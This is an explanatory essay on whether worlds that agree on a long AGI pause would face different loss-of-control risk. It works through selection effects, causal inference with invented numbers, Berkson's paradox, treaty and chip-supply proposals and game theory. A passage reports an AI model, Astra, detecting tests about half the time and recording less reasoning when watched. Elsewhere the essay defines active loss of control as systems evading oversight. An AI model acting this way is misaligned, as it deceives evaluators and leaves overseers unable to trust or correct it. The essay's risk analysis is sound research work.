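# Do Worlds That Coordinate a Long Pause on AGI Face a Different Risk of Losing Control of It?

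## What is being compared when we ask whether worlds that pause are safer?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Some researchers fear that people would permanently lose control of such systems, and some of them want the United States, China and the other main AI powers to agree on a long pause before anyone builds them. Suppose these powers do agree, the pause lasts ten or twenty years, and AGI arrives afterwards. Someone who knew only this about the future should revise their estimate of the danger, but it is unclear in which direction. The governments reached a very difficult agreement, which seems reassuring, but they may have done so because the technology had started to look frightening.

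Writers who make such comparisons use *world* to mean one possible course of the future, with its institutions, beliefs and technical facts. The other worlds need not physically exist. We take the futures in which governments agree on a long pause and AGI comes later, and ask whether people lose control of AGI in a larger or smaller share of them than of the futures without a pause.

Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that no state-level pause existed in December 2026 and that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. With no paused world to observe, anyone answering the question has to rely on argument, formal models, forecasters' judgment, and analogies with older moratoriums, such as the one biologists placed on recombinant DNA research in 1974.

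### What counts as losing control

People use "loss of control" for anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to human extinction. The International AI Safety Report, a review by scientists from many countries, applies it to AI systems that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) splits the range into three grades. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control is severe, but people can still interrupt it. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

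The question about pauses concerns the strict end of that range, where losing control means that AI systems act against human intentions in a way humans cannot reverse, up to permanent disempowerment or extinction. A world could therefore suffer a dozen deviations, and even a week in which runaway software agents shut down half its banks, and still count as having kept control.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also distinguishes between passive and active loss of control, following the International AI Safety Report. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing the same or because they trust the systems' decisions. In active loss of control, the systems evade human oversight or work against it. An agreement to stop racing directly affects passive loss of control, since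 competition drives a good part of it. Its effect on active loss of control depends much more on what researchers learn during the pause.

### Kinds of pause

A *brief* pause lasts months. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories had complied, an observer would have learned fairly little about what kind of world this is, because participants give up little by pausing for six months. A delay by a single company is even weaker evidence. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the AI company Anthropic decided in late 2026 to put off training a new model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American firms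 are rarely more than a few months apart.

A *conditional* pause starts when a trigger occurs, typically a test finding that a model can do something dangerous, and ends when the developers can show that they have dealt with the problem. Amodei wants the US government to have a similar power to halt work on any model that has grown too powerful to contain easily. Someone who learns that such a pause has begun also learns that the trigger occurred. That is bad news about the technology, even if it is encouraging that people stopped.

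A *long* pause is a halt on frontier AI development that the main AI powers agree on and that lasts at least five years or has no end date. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, are among the researchers who have proposed a pause of about ten years. Under their plan, chip makers would stop producing chips that can train new models and would make only chips that run existing ones. Holliday told Nautilus that the plan covers only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing too. This assumption is reasonable, but it means that the plan's ten-year pause would happen only in worlds where both countries were already willing to pause on those terms.

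*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a five-year pause. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond any human expert), halt frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. In between, each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. By the definition of AGI above, that world arguably has AGI before its pause starts and builds something stronger after 2040.

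Other definitions give a different answer. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a call for essays from a large grantmaking foundation, also require AGI to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks for roughly what a human costs, or less. An expert-level system that cost ten times an expert's salary in 2035 would fail that test. But *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause that everyone obeys. The same system might therefore become cheap enough to pass in 2038 without any new training, so forecasters who talk about "AGI after a pause" may have different events in mind.

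An *indefinite* pause is a long pause with no end date, so it lasts until somebody lifts it or it fails. In practice, one kind of pause can turn into another. For example, after the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, and the country ended up abandoning nuclear power altogether. AGI can come after a long pause in two ways. In an *authorised restart*, the parties decide together that they can now build AGI safely. In a *breakdown*, the pause ends because somebody defects, develops AI in secret or stops enforcing the rules.

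### Late, and late by agreement

Asking whether a pause makes AGI safer is different from asking whether AGI is safer if it comes later. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, asked something close to the second question in a forum post, *do earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*. He meant a better chance of building "Friendly AI", AI whose goals are good for humanity, before somebody built unfriendly AI. He expected Friendly AI to need long chains of mathematical insight that researchers have to work through in order. He thought work on unfriendly AI would be easier to split among many teams and would gain more from raw computing power. Slower growth would then push back the deadline for building Friendly AI and improve its chances, and he wrote that he would prefer to live in a world where the default date was 2055 rather than 2035.

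Several commenters objected that he had not said why growth was slow. One wrote that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy while speeding up research on technologies with military uses. Another wanted AGI to arrive in a society with high trust and little scarcity, and worried that slow growth would make people bitter and cutthroat. Another objection was that slower growth would delay the outcome without changing it if it held back safe and unsafe AI in the same proportion.

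Issa Rice made the point about causes more generally in *Late singularity*, a short note on the personal wiki Issawiki. The singularity is the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast, and Rice calls it late if it comes 200 or more years from now. Rice lists five considerations that bear on whether a late singularity would be good news. The right-hand column below adds how much of each still applies when the delay comes from an agreement to wait.

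| Rice's consideration | What it suggests about risk | What remains if people agreed to wait |
|---|---|---|
| AGI turned out to be much harder to build than expected | Bad, for anyone who thinks safety is much harder still: unenhanced humans may be unable to solve it | Little, because the agreement already accounts for the delay |
| Institutions turned out much worse than expected, and research stagnated in universities and companies alike | Bad: people so poor at coordinating probably cannot solve safety either | Very little, because such institutions would hardly have kept a long pause |
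| People got far more time to work on safety | Good | All of it, if safety research goes on during the pause |
| People were very good at coordinating and slowed AI down | Good, by implication | This is the case in question |
| Hardware and other technologies moved a long way ahead | Unclear: the world before AGI looks very different | Much of it, unless the agreement restricts hardware too |

Extra time and better hardware are consequences of lateness, and they turn up whatever caused it (a ten-year pause brings much less of either than Rice's two centuries). Difficulty, bad institutions and good coordination are rival *explanations* of lateness. They are why Rice finds the probability of doom, given AGI after 2220, so tricky to work out. A forecaster who does not know the explanation has to average over all of them:

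P(doom | late) = sum over causes of P(cause | late) × P(doom | late, cause)

Suppose a forecaster thinks that 50% of the worlds where AGI arrives late are late because AGI was hard, 30% because institutions failed, and 20% because people agreed to wait. She puts the risk of losing control in these groups at 40%, 30% and 10%, so her estimate for late worlds overall is 0.20 + 0.09 + 0.02, or 31%. If she learns that the delay came from an agreement, her estimate drops to 10%, even though the length of the delay hasn't changed. With different numbers, her estimate could have risen instead. Evidence about late AGI in general is therefore a poor guide to AGI that came late because people agreed to wait.

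### Why did they agree?

The same difficulty applies to an agreement to wait, because the agreement has causes too. Perhaps the governments were good at making deals, or they were scared, or engineers had told them that the problem looked hopeless. Any of these could be a trait that pausing worlds share.

- *Coordination capacity* is how readily a world's main actors reach, verify and keep agreements: actors who have it could also agree on safety standards when they come to build AGI, though they could equally well pool their work in one joint project, where no rival would be around to notice a mistake.
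- *Shared worry* is how seriously people take the danger: worried developers may test more before they build, but the worry may have come from AI systems that really had begun to misbehave.
- *Alignment difficulty* is how much time and work it takes to build AGI that reliably does what its developers intend: governments may pause more often where the problem is hard, which would make pausing worlds more dangerous, or where its symptoms appeared early and plainly, which would give researchers something to study.

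Countries that are worried enough about AI may pause even if they are bad at coordinating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model two countries, one ahead of the other in AI. If both believe that a catastrophe would be bad enough, neither has any real gain to expect from racing, and pausing is the rational choice for each. Under other conditions in the model, both would prefer to stop together but each is afraid of being the only one to stop, so the outcome depends on diplomatic trust. A pause in the first situation is mainly evidence that the countries are worried, while a pause in the second is also evidence that they can coordinate.

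People disagree about how hard alignment is even in the actual world. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus and cites Anthropic's view that alignment could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. The dispute will not end soon if *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is right that nobody can have decisive evidence either way until sufficiently capable systems exist.

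Any of these traits could make the two groups of worlds differ in risk even if the pause itself did nothing.

### Total risk and conditional risk

The discussion so far has been about *conditional risk*, the probability of catastrophic loss of control given that somebody builds AGI. Schukraft and Favaloro asked their essayists for a conditional risk when they asked how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AGI is if AGI arrives by 2070. *Total risk* has no such condition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time, including catastrophes unrelated to AI. For loss of control alone, total risk is the probability that anyone ever builds AGI multiplied by the conditional risk.

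The two measures can rank worlds in opposite orders. Imagine 100 worlds without a pause, of which 95 build AGI and 19 lose control of it. Their conditional risk is 19 out of 95, or 20%, and their total risk is 19%. Now imagine 100 worlds with a long pause. In 40 of them the pause never ends. The other 60 build AGI and 15 lose control of it, so their conditional risk is 25% and the total risk across all 100 is 15%. Someone worried only about AI should choose to be born into the group that pauses, unless they already know that their world will build AGI, in which case they should prefer the other group.

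The 40 worlds that never build AGI cause the reversal. They avoid this danger completely, so they don't count toward the conditional figure. If they are the most careful worlds in the group, excluding them makes the other 60 look worse, even though nobody in those 60 has become more careless. Adding a date to the condition excludes more worlds. Under Schukraft and Favaloro's wording, a world that pauses in 2035 and builds AGI in 2075 is excluded, just like one that never builds it.

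Part of the change of mind in the opening puzzle therefore comes from learning that AGI has arrived, which the earlier estimates treated as uncertain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that someone who sees a small risk, conditional on something likely but not certain such as AGI by a given date, can sometimes expect to become more worried before becoming less so. In the example, news that AGI has arrived raises the estimate from 19% to 20% in worlds without a pause, and from 15% to 25% in worlds with one. The second increase is larger mainly because AGI was much less certain to arrive in those worlds. To find out whether AGI is more dangerous in worlds that paused, one has to compare the 25% with the 20% and then explain the five-point difference.

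## How can the kind of world be separated from the effect of the pause?

Doctors often have to explain a gap of this kind, and digoxin, a heart drug, is a well-studied case. *Digoxin Use and Adverse Outcomes in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* pooled 22 studies of more than 500,000 people with an irregular heartbeat and found about 19 more deaths a year for every 1,000 patients among those who took the drug. Digoxin may not have caused all of these extra deaths, because doctors are more likely to prescribe it to patients whose hearts are failing badly or whose heartbeat has resisted other treatment, and such patients tend to die sooner with or without it.

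In a randomised trial, chance decides who takes the drug, so the sicker patients don't all end up in one group. In the 1990s, researchers gave 6,800 heart-failure patients either digoxin or a placebo at random and followed them for about three years. *Digoxin Revisited* (Saad, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34.8% of the digoxin group died, against 35.1% of the placebo group.

These patients had heart failure and a regular heartbeat, so they differ from the people in the 22 studies, and both results could be right. In *Digoxin–mortality*, Aguirre Dávila, Weber and colleagues (2019) made a cleaner comparison within the trial. Some patients who had been taking digoxin before they joined were randomly assigned to the placebo. Their risk was still about 24% higher than that of patients who had not been taking it. Unless stopping the drug harmed them, their risk was higher because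 doctors had prescribed digoxin to sicker patients, not because of the drug itself.

Governments may likewise pause because their world is in trouble. They may also pause because it is unusually well run, which would create the opposite bias. Nobody can assign pauses at random, so the reasoning below relies on this analogy and on invented numbers.

### Two risks for each world

Statisticians define two *potential outcomes* for each patient, one with the drug and one without it. Only one occurs, so nobody can observe the difference between them for a single patient.

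Each world has two potential outcomes. R₁ is the risk that the world would lose control of AGI if its governments agreed on a long pause, and R₀ is the risk if they did not. The effect of the pause in that world is R₁ − R₀, which is negative if the pause lowers the risk. We assume for now that AGI eventually arrives in every world, which leaves out worlds where the pause never ends.

An observer who could count worlds would see R₁ in those that paused and R₀ in those that did not. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter on experiments in economics, splits an observed difference like this into two parts. Applied to pauses, the equation is:

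E[R₁ | pause] − E[R₀ | no pause] = E[R₁ − R₀ | pause] + (E[R₀ | pause] − E[R₀ | no pause])

E means "the average of", taken over the worlds described after the bar. The left-hand side is the gap in risk between the two groups. On the right, E[R₁ − R₀ | pause] is the average effect of the pause in the worlds that paused. The bracket is the selection effect, which is the gap in risk there would have been if neither group had paused.

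The equation holds whatever the facts about AI are, because it only subtracts the average R₀ of the pausing worlds and adds it back. That average is the risk those worlds would have run if they had not paused. It is the only quantity in the equation that nobody could observe, even if they could see every world.

A randomised trial balances the two groups' potential outcomes, so the bracket is zero apart from chance. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes this balance as the fundamental benefit of randomisation. Without randomisation, the size and direction of the bracket depend on who takes the treatment and why.

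To use the equation for pauses, a forecaster also has to decide when the pause starts. An accident that frightens governments into negotiating happens before the pause, so it is part of the kind of world and counts towards selection. Trust that inspectors build up in the sixth year of the pause is part of its effect.

The benefits of negotiating are harder to classify. Suppose American and Chinese officials talk for three years and come away with hotlines and a working knowledge of each other's laboratories. If a forecaster compares a world where the treaty is signed with one where it collapses on the last day, both worlds have these benefits, so she will attribute them to selection. If she compares the first world with one where nobody negotiated, she will count them as an effect of the pause. Both comparisons are reasonable, but two forecasters who choose differently can disagree about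 how much a pause helps even if they agree on everything that would happen.

### A thousand invented worlds

An example with 1,000 imaginary worlds, in which all the numbers are made up, shows how the two parts of the gap behave. Coordination is strong in 30% of the worlds and weak in the rest. Alignment is hard in half of the worlds and tractable in the other half. The two traits are independent, so alignment is hard equally often whether coordination is strong or weak.

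| Kind of world | Number of worlds | Risk without a pause | Chance of pausing | Worlds that pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordination, tractable alignment | 150 | 10% | 20% | 30 |
| Strong coordination, hard alignment | 150 | 50% | 40% | 60 |
| Weak coordination, tractable alignment | 350 | 20% | 2% | 7 |
| Weak coordination, hard alignment | 350 | 80% | 4% | 14 |

Governments pause in 111 of these worlds, or 11.1%. Suppose first that pausing does nothing, perhaps because researchers waste the extra years. On average, 45.6 of the 111 pausing worlds (41%) then lose control of AGI, compared with 394.4 of the other 889 (44%). The pausing worlds are three percentage points safer only because the kinds of worlds that pause were already less likely to lose control.

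The gap is this small because two large differences nearly cancel. Coordination is strong in 81% of the pausing worlds and only 24% of the rest, which makes the pausing worlds safer. Alignment is hard in 67% of them and 48% of the rest, which makes them more dangerous.

A small change in the assumptions would reverse this result. In the table, governments are twice as likely to pause if alignment is hard. If they were three times as likely, with everything else unchanged (including the 111 pauses), the pausing worlds would be slightly more dangerous than the others, at about 45% compared with 44%. The two groups would be equally dangerous at a ratio of about 2.75. Nobody knows the real ratio that precisely, and the other numbers in the table are just as uncertain.

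Changing the reason for pausing makes a much bigger difference. If only coordination affects whether governments pause, and they do so in 30% of strongly coordinated worlds and 3% of weakly coordinated ones, the risk is 34% in the pausing worlds and 45% in the rest. If only difficulty matters, and governments pause in 14.8% of hard worlds and 7.4% of tractable ones, the figures are 53% and 43%. Both cases keep the same 1,000 worlds and 111 pauses, and the pause still has no effect on the risk in any of them. Yet someone who looked only at the totals would call pausing worlds safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

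In the next example, the pause halves the risk in every world that adopts it. The last three columns are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the pausing worlds are safer.

| What makes governments pause | Risk in pausing worlds | Risk in the rest | Gap | Effect of the pause | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits, as in the first table | 20.5% | 44.4% | −23.8 | −20.5 | −3.3 |
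| Coordination only | 16.9% | 45.3% | −28.4 | −16.9 | −11.5 |
| Difficulty only | 26.5% | 42.9% | −16.4 | −26.5 | +10.1 |

When both traits matter, about 3 points of the 24-point gap come from selection and the rest from the pause. Across the three cases, the wider the gap, the less the pause helps. The gap is widest when coordination alone drives pausing, but the pause removes the fewest points there because the worlds that pause had less risk to begin with. The gap is narrowest when difficulty alone drives pausing, where the pause removes the most points.

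A weaker pause could even look harmful. If it cut the risk in each world by only a tenth, and difficulty were the only factor in whether governments adopted it, the pausing worlds would lose control 48% of the time and the others 43%.

The same problem arises when measuring how hospitals affect health. *The Experimental Ideal* uses a 2005 American survey in which people rated their health from excellent (1) to poor (5). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the previous year averaged 2.79, and everyone else averaged 2.07. The obvious explanation is that people go to hospital when they are ill, although some do catch infections there.

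The pause can also change risk by different amounts in worlds that paused and worlds that did not. *A First Course in Causal Inference* distinguishes the average effect of a treatment on those who received it from the average effect it would have had on those who did not. In the first row of the last table, pausing removes 20.5 points of risk from the worlds that paused and would have removed 22.2 from the rest. If difficulty alone drives pausing, the corresponding figures are 26.5 and 21.4. Someone trying to persuade a reluctant government therefore can't assume it would get the same benefit as willing governments did. The effect could differ again in worlds that would pause with a little more encouragement.

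### Comparing worlds of the same kind

If the observer could tell which of the four kinds each world belonged to, she could remove the selection effect by comparing worlds of the same kind. If the pause halves every risk, then among worlds with strong coordination and hard alignment, 25% of those that pause lose control, compared with 50% of those that don't, a difference of 25 percentage points. The differences for the other kinds are 5, 10 and 40 points. The average of the four, weighted by how many worlds of each kind paused, is 20.5 points, which is the true effect of the pause in the worlds that paused.

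Medical researchers try to separate the effect of a treatment from the kind of patient who receives it. They adjust for age, severity of disease and whatever else is on record, and compare treated and untreated patients who are alike on those measures. The results are mixed. Aguirre Dávila and colleagues found that adjustment could not fully account for the extra risk of patients on digoxin, even in a trial whose doctors had documented their patients well.

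Rush, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Association is not causation*, checked how often such adjustments succeed. They collected 158 adjusted estimates of how six kinds of heart-failure treatment are related to deaths, all from studies in which nobody had randomised the treatment, and set them beside 25 randomised trials. For patients whose hearts pump weakly, the comparison came out differently from drug to drug:

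| Treatment | Effect on deaths in randomised trials | Estimates from other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-blockers | Fewer deaths | 16 of 18 found fewer deaths |
| Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists | Fewer deaths | 1 of 12 found fewer deaths |
| Statins | No difference | 14 of 17 found fewer deaths |
| Digoxin | No difference | 5 of 10 found more deaths, 1 found fewer |

The adjusted studies were right about beta-blockers, but they missed a real benefit in one case and found a nonexistent one in another. More data did not necessarily help. The largest study of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists covered 18,852 Swedish patients and matched those who took the drug with similar patients who did not. The death rate was still 10% higher among those who took it, although drugs of this class had reduced deaths in two major trials. Someone with only the adjusted estimates could not have known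 for which of the four treatments they were correct.

Anyone comparing worlds has much less to work with, because there are no paused worlds to put in a database and no agreed measure of how hard alignment is. She can still make the comparison in her head by fixing a kind of world, estimating its risk with and without a pause, and separately estimating how likely governments in that kind of world are to pause. This won't make her guesses any better. But if she thinks pausing worlds are much safer and a colleague thinks they are no safer, they can at least find out whether they disagree about what a pause does or about who would agree to one.

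### Berkson's paradox

Comparing worlds of the same kind can go wrong in a less obvious way when someone looks only at those that paused. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* explains the problem with an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose that ear infections and throat infections have nothing to do with each other. A patient at the clinic who has no ear infection is nevertheless more likely to have a throat infection, because something must have brought them there. The effect takes its name from Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, who described it in the 1940s. (Epidemiologists often keep the term "selection bias" for distortions of this sort, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains, whereas economists use it for the whole bracket in the equation above.)

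Pauses could produce the same pattern as the clinic. In a modified version of the invented example, governments pause if coordination is strong, which is true in 30% of worlds, or if an AI incident has given an unmistakable warning, which happens in 20%. Either condition is enough, no world pauses without at least one, and the two are independent. Of 1,000 worlds, 300 have strong coordination. All 300 pause, and 60 of them had a warning. Of the 700 weakly coordinated worlds, only the 140 that had a warning pause. Among the worlds that pause, then, all of the weakly coordinated ones had a warning, compared with 20% of the strongly coordinated ones. Across all 1,000 worlds, warnings are equally common in both groups.

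This changes what people in a paused world should infer about their own situation. Suppose a historian knows that her world paused but not whether a warning came first. Warnings occurred in 200 of the 440 pausing worlds, so she puts the chance that hers had one at 45%. She then learns that its governments struggled to agree even on minor matters. Now she can be certain there was a warning, because such governments would not have paused without one. If she had learned instead that they settled most of their disputes quickly, her estimate would have dropped to 20%.

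She should not conclude that good coordination prevents AI incidents. *Bell Correlations as Selection Artefacts* (2023) makes the general point that we cannot normally infer from such correlations what would have happened if one of the causes had been different. If governments in one of the 140 weakly coordinated worlds had coordinated better, the incident would still have happened and they would still have paused.

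Unrelated causes do not always become linked in this way. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, give a formula for two traits that are each either present or absent. For pauses it becomes:

link = P(pause | both traits) × P(pause | neither trait) ÷ (P(pause | only the first) × P(pause | only the second))

If the traits are independent across all worlds, a link of 1 means they are also independent among the worlds that paused. If the link is below 1, finding one trait in a paused world makes the other less likely, and if it is above 1, more likely. In the example with the warning, worlds with neither trait never pause, so the link is 0, its lowest possible value.

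For the original 1,000 worlds, with coordination and difficulty as the traits, the formula gives (40% × 2%) ÷ (20% × 4%), which equals 1. Alignment is hard in two thirds of the pausing worlds whether coordination is strong (60 of 90) or weak (14 of 21), because strong coordination always multiplies the chance of a pause by ten and hard alignment always doubles it. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) extends this to traits that come in degrees, under standard statistical models, so the result does not depend on sorting worlds into just hard and tractable.

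Among the 889 worlds that did not pause, however, alignment is hard in 43% of the strongly coordinated worlds and 49% of the weakly coordinated ones. The share is lower in the strongly coordinated worlds because so many of those with hard alignment paused and are therefore not in this group.

If a pause usually needs both causes, the link becomes positive. Suppose governments pause in 40% of worlds that have both strong coordination and a warning, 2% of worlds with only one of them, and 1% of worlds with neither. The link is then 10. With the same starting frequencies as before, 83% of strongly coordinated pausing worlds had a warning, against 33% of weakly coordinated ones. Jiang and Ding point out that the associations in Berkson's own numerical examples were also positive, although descriptions of his paradox usually mention spurious negative ones.

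It is not clear whether real pauses would need both fear and coordination or only one of them. Either may be enough if sufficient fear can replace coordination, as it can in the two-country model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. But frightened governments might stop for a few months on their own and then fail to agree on who inspects which data centre, and that halt would not count as a long pause. This makes it more likely that long pauses need both causes. If they do, people in a paused world who notice that their governments work together well should also think it more likely that something alarming happened first.

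## Would a world able to agree on a pause also handle AGI better?

The main reason to think worlds with a long pause would be safer is that such a pause is hard to arrange. Rival governments have to give up something valuable at the same time, check that the others have done so too, and punish anyone who cheats. If they manage this and AGI comes later, they can use the same diplomats, inspectors and penalties to keep their laboratories from racing, to share safety methods that work, and to call a second halt if a system starts to misbehave. The ability to coordinate would make a pause more likely and, separately, make AGI less dangerous. Paused worlds would then lose control less often even if nobody learned anything during the pause.

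The evidence for this argument is a draft treaty, proposals by people who mostly want a pause, and comparisons with arms control. The numerical examples below use invented figures.

Coordination most obviously helps by reducing racing. The paper *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow itself down but none can slow the others. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. If a treaty held every competitor to the same requirements, OpenAI would have no grounds to use that clause. Even enemies can agree to such treaties. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

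The ability to coordinate helps less with judging whether a particular system is safe. Inspectors can count chips, but a model's safety is harder to check. When safety researchers tested OpenAI's model Astra in 2026, they found that about half the time it could detect that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. 80,000 Hours reports that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Two governments that cooperated well would have been just as unable to interpret the results, although they might have found it easier to wait.

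### What a pause would demand

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft gives some idea of how much capacity a pause would take. They want a halt that could last decades, beginning before anyone builds AGI that can automate AI research.

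The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, but nearly every other country would have to join or comply. The MIRI team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Reluctant states would get security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and might face sanctions for refusing.

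Developers could not use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train a model. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need approval and would train under supervision. The limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public when the team wrote, took about four times the limit.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would look for the rest through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. The team doubts that voluntary registration would be enough, because each side would assume the other was hiding chips.

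Governments would also have to restrict research. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI by about two thirds a year, so if research continued, people could eventually build dangerous AI on ordinary computers. The MIRI team thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for officials to interview them and check what they are working on. If somebody still tried to build superintelligence, the members could use diplomacy and sanctions first, then stronger steps to disrupt the project.

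A world that did all this would have shown a great ability to coordinate. It would also have built some of what it needs to handle AGI, since the conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the halt include years of successful alignment research and a globally monitored development project. But they also say that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and other researchers think a pause could be much less demanding.

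### The chip supply chain

In October 2026, a team of 26 researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", Fithian and Holliday's plan to stop making training chips for about ten years. The plan relies on how few companies can make AI chips. Fithian and Holliday explain the supply chain in an English article for Mint, written with the economist Barry Eichengreen, and the trio's *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* gives the same account in Spanish. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it buys their mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

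Cheating would also have to be on a very large scale to be worthwhile. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Krueger (2026) writes in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that he and his co-authors think governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips, but Fithian says some tools for checking how people use the chips are still in development.

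AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a simpler approach, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies. They could read messages, work logs and code, and see how much computing power each project uses. On this view, governments already have the means to verify a slowdown and lack only the will.

The easier a pause is to enforce, the less we learn about a world from the fact that it paused. If ten countries made advanced lithography machines, the same governments might try to pause and fail. So if they did pause successfully, that would be evidence about the chip industry as much as about the governments.

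The 1,000 invented worlds from earlier, 300 of them strongly coordinated, show how large this effect could be. Suppose again that only coordination affects whether governments pause, and that the pause itself doesn't change the risk.

| | Pause hard to enforce | Pause easy to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly coordinated worlds that pause | 30% (90 worlds) | 60% (180 worlds) |
| Weakly coordinated worlds that pause | 3% (21 worlds) | 30% (210 worlds) |
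| Share of pausing worlds with strong coordination | 81% | 46% |
| Risk in pausing worlds | 34% | 41% |
| Risk in the rest | 45% | 46% |

Easier enforcement cuts the gap in risk from 11.5 percentage points to 5.3. This does not make pausing a worse idea, because if the pause did reduce risk, more than three times as many worlds would benefit.

Supporters of the coordination argument can reply that governments could use the bottleneck again. If they can stop the production of training chips in 2028, perhaps they can also do it in 2040, when AGI is being tested and something goes wrong. This reply holds only if the bottleneck lasts. China has been trying to build the whole supply chain at home. Fithian thinks it is still far from succeeding, but the industry can change a lot in ten years.

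Another reply is that enforcement may not be the main obstacle. Holliday thinks the hardest part of the plan may be finding the political will to carry it out. If so, a pause would still be important evidence about a world, but mostly about how badly its leaders wanted to stop.

### Similar worlds, different luck

Two worlds with equally capable governments could also end up on different paths by chance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do. If the United States and China would each pause once sure that the other would too, as Holliday and Fithian assume, they are instead in an assurance game. Each cell in the table below gives country A's payoff and then country B's, in arbitrary units.

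| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both countries are pausing, neither gains by racing, since it would get 3 instead of 4. If both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the countries expect of each other. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B pauses. A expects 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so it pauses if p is above two thirds. In one world p is 70% and the countries pause. In another it is 65%, perhaps because a spying scandal broke the week before the summit, and they race. The first world pauses because of this difference in expectations, not because it has better institutions.

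A pause that depends partly on luck is still some evidence of capacity, though weaker, because good inspectors make it less dangerous to be the only country that pauses. Suppose they catch a cheat early enough that the country still pausing gets 1 instead of 0. Then a country will pause if p is above one half. If p is the same for both countries in a world and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, worlds with good inspectors pause half the time and the others a third of the time. If 30% of worlds have good inspectors, 39% of the worlds that pause do. That is much weaker evidence than the 81% in the example where a pause was hard to enforce.

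Governments can also try to change what the other side expects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei, whose essay Lifland is answering, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first. In the game, that worry suggests a low p, which Lifland hopes to raise.

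We can learn more from a pause if the real situation is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Replacing each 3 in the table with a 5 makes racing the better choice whatever the other country does. The two governments would then need penalties or some other way to make cheating unattractive, because happening to expect each other to pause would not be enough.

### Agreements that somebody imposes

Some agreements reflect one country's power more than a general skill at coordinating. The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues this about nuclear weapons. Four more countries have acquired them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the article argues that American power did far more than the treaty to keep others from following. It says most American allies stopped short of building a bomb because they expected the United States to defend them.

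A dominant country could similarly force others to pause by cutting off their chips. It might then build AGI with little competition, which would reduce the pressure to cut corners. But other governments would have learned to obey or to hide things, and nobody outside the dominant country might be able to inspect its laboratories. A forecaster shouldn't assume that such a world has trust or mutual inspection.

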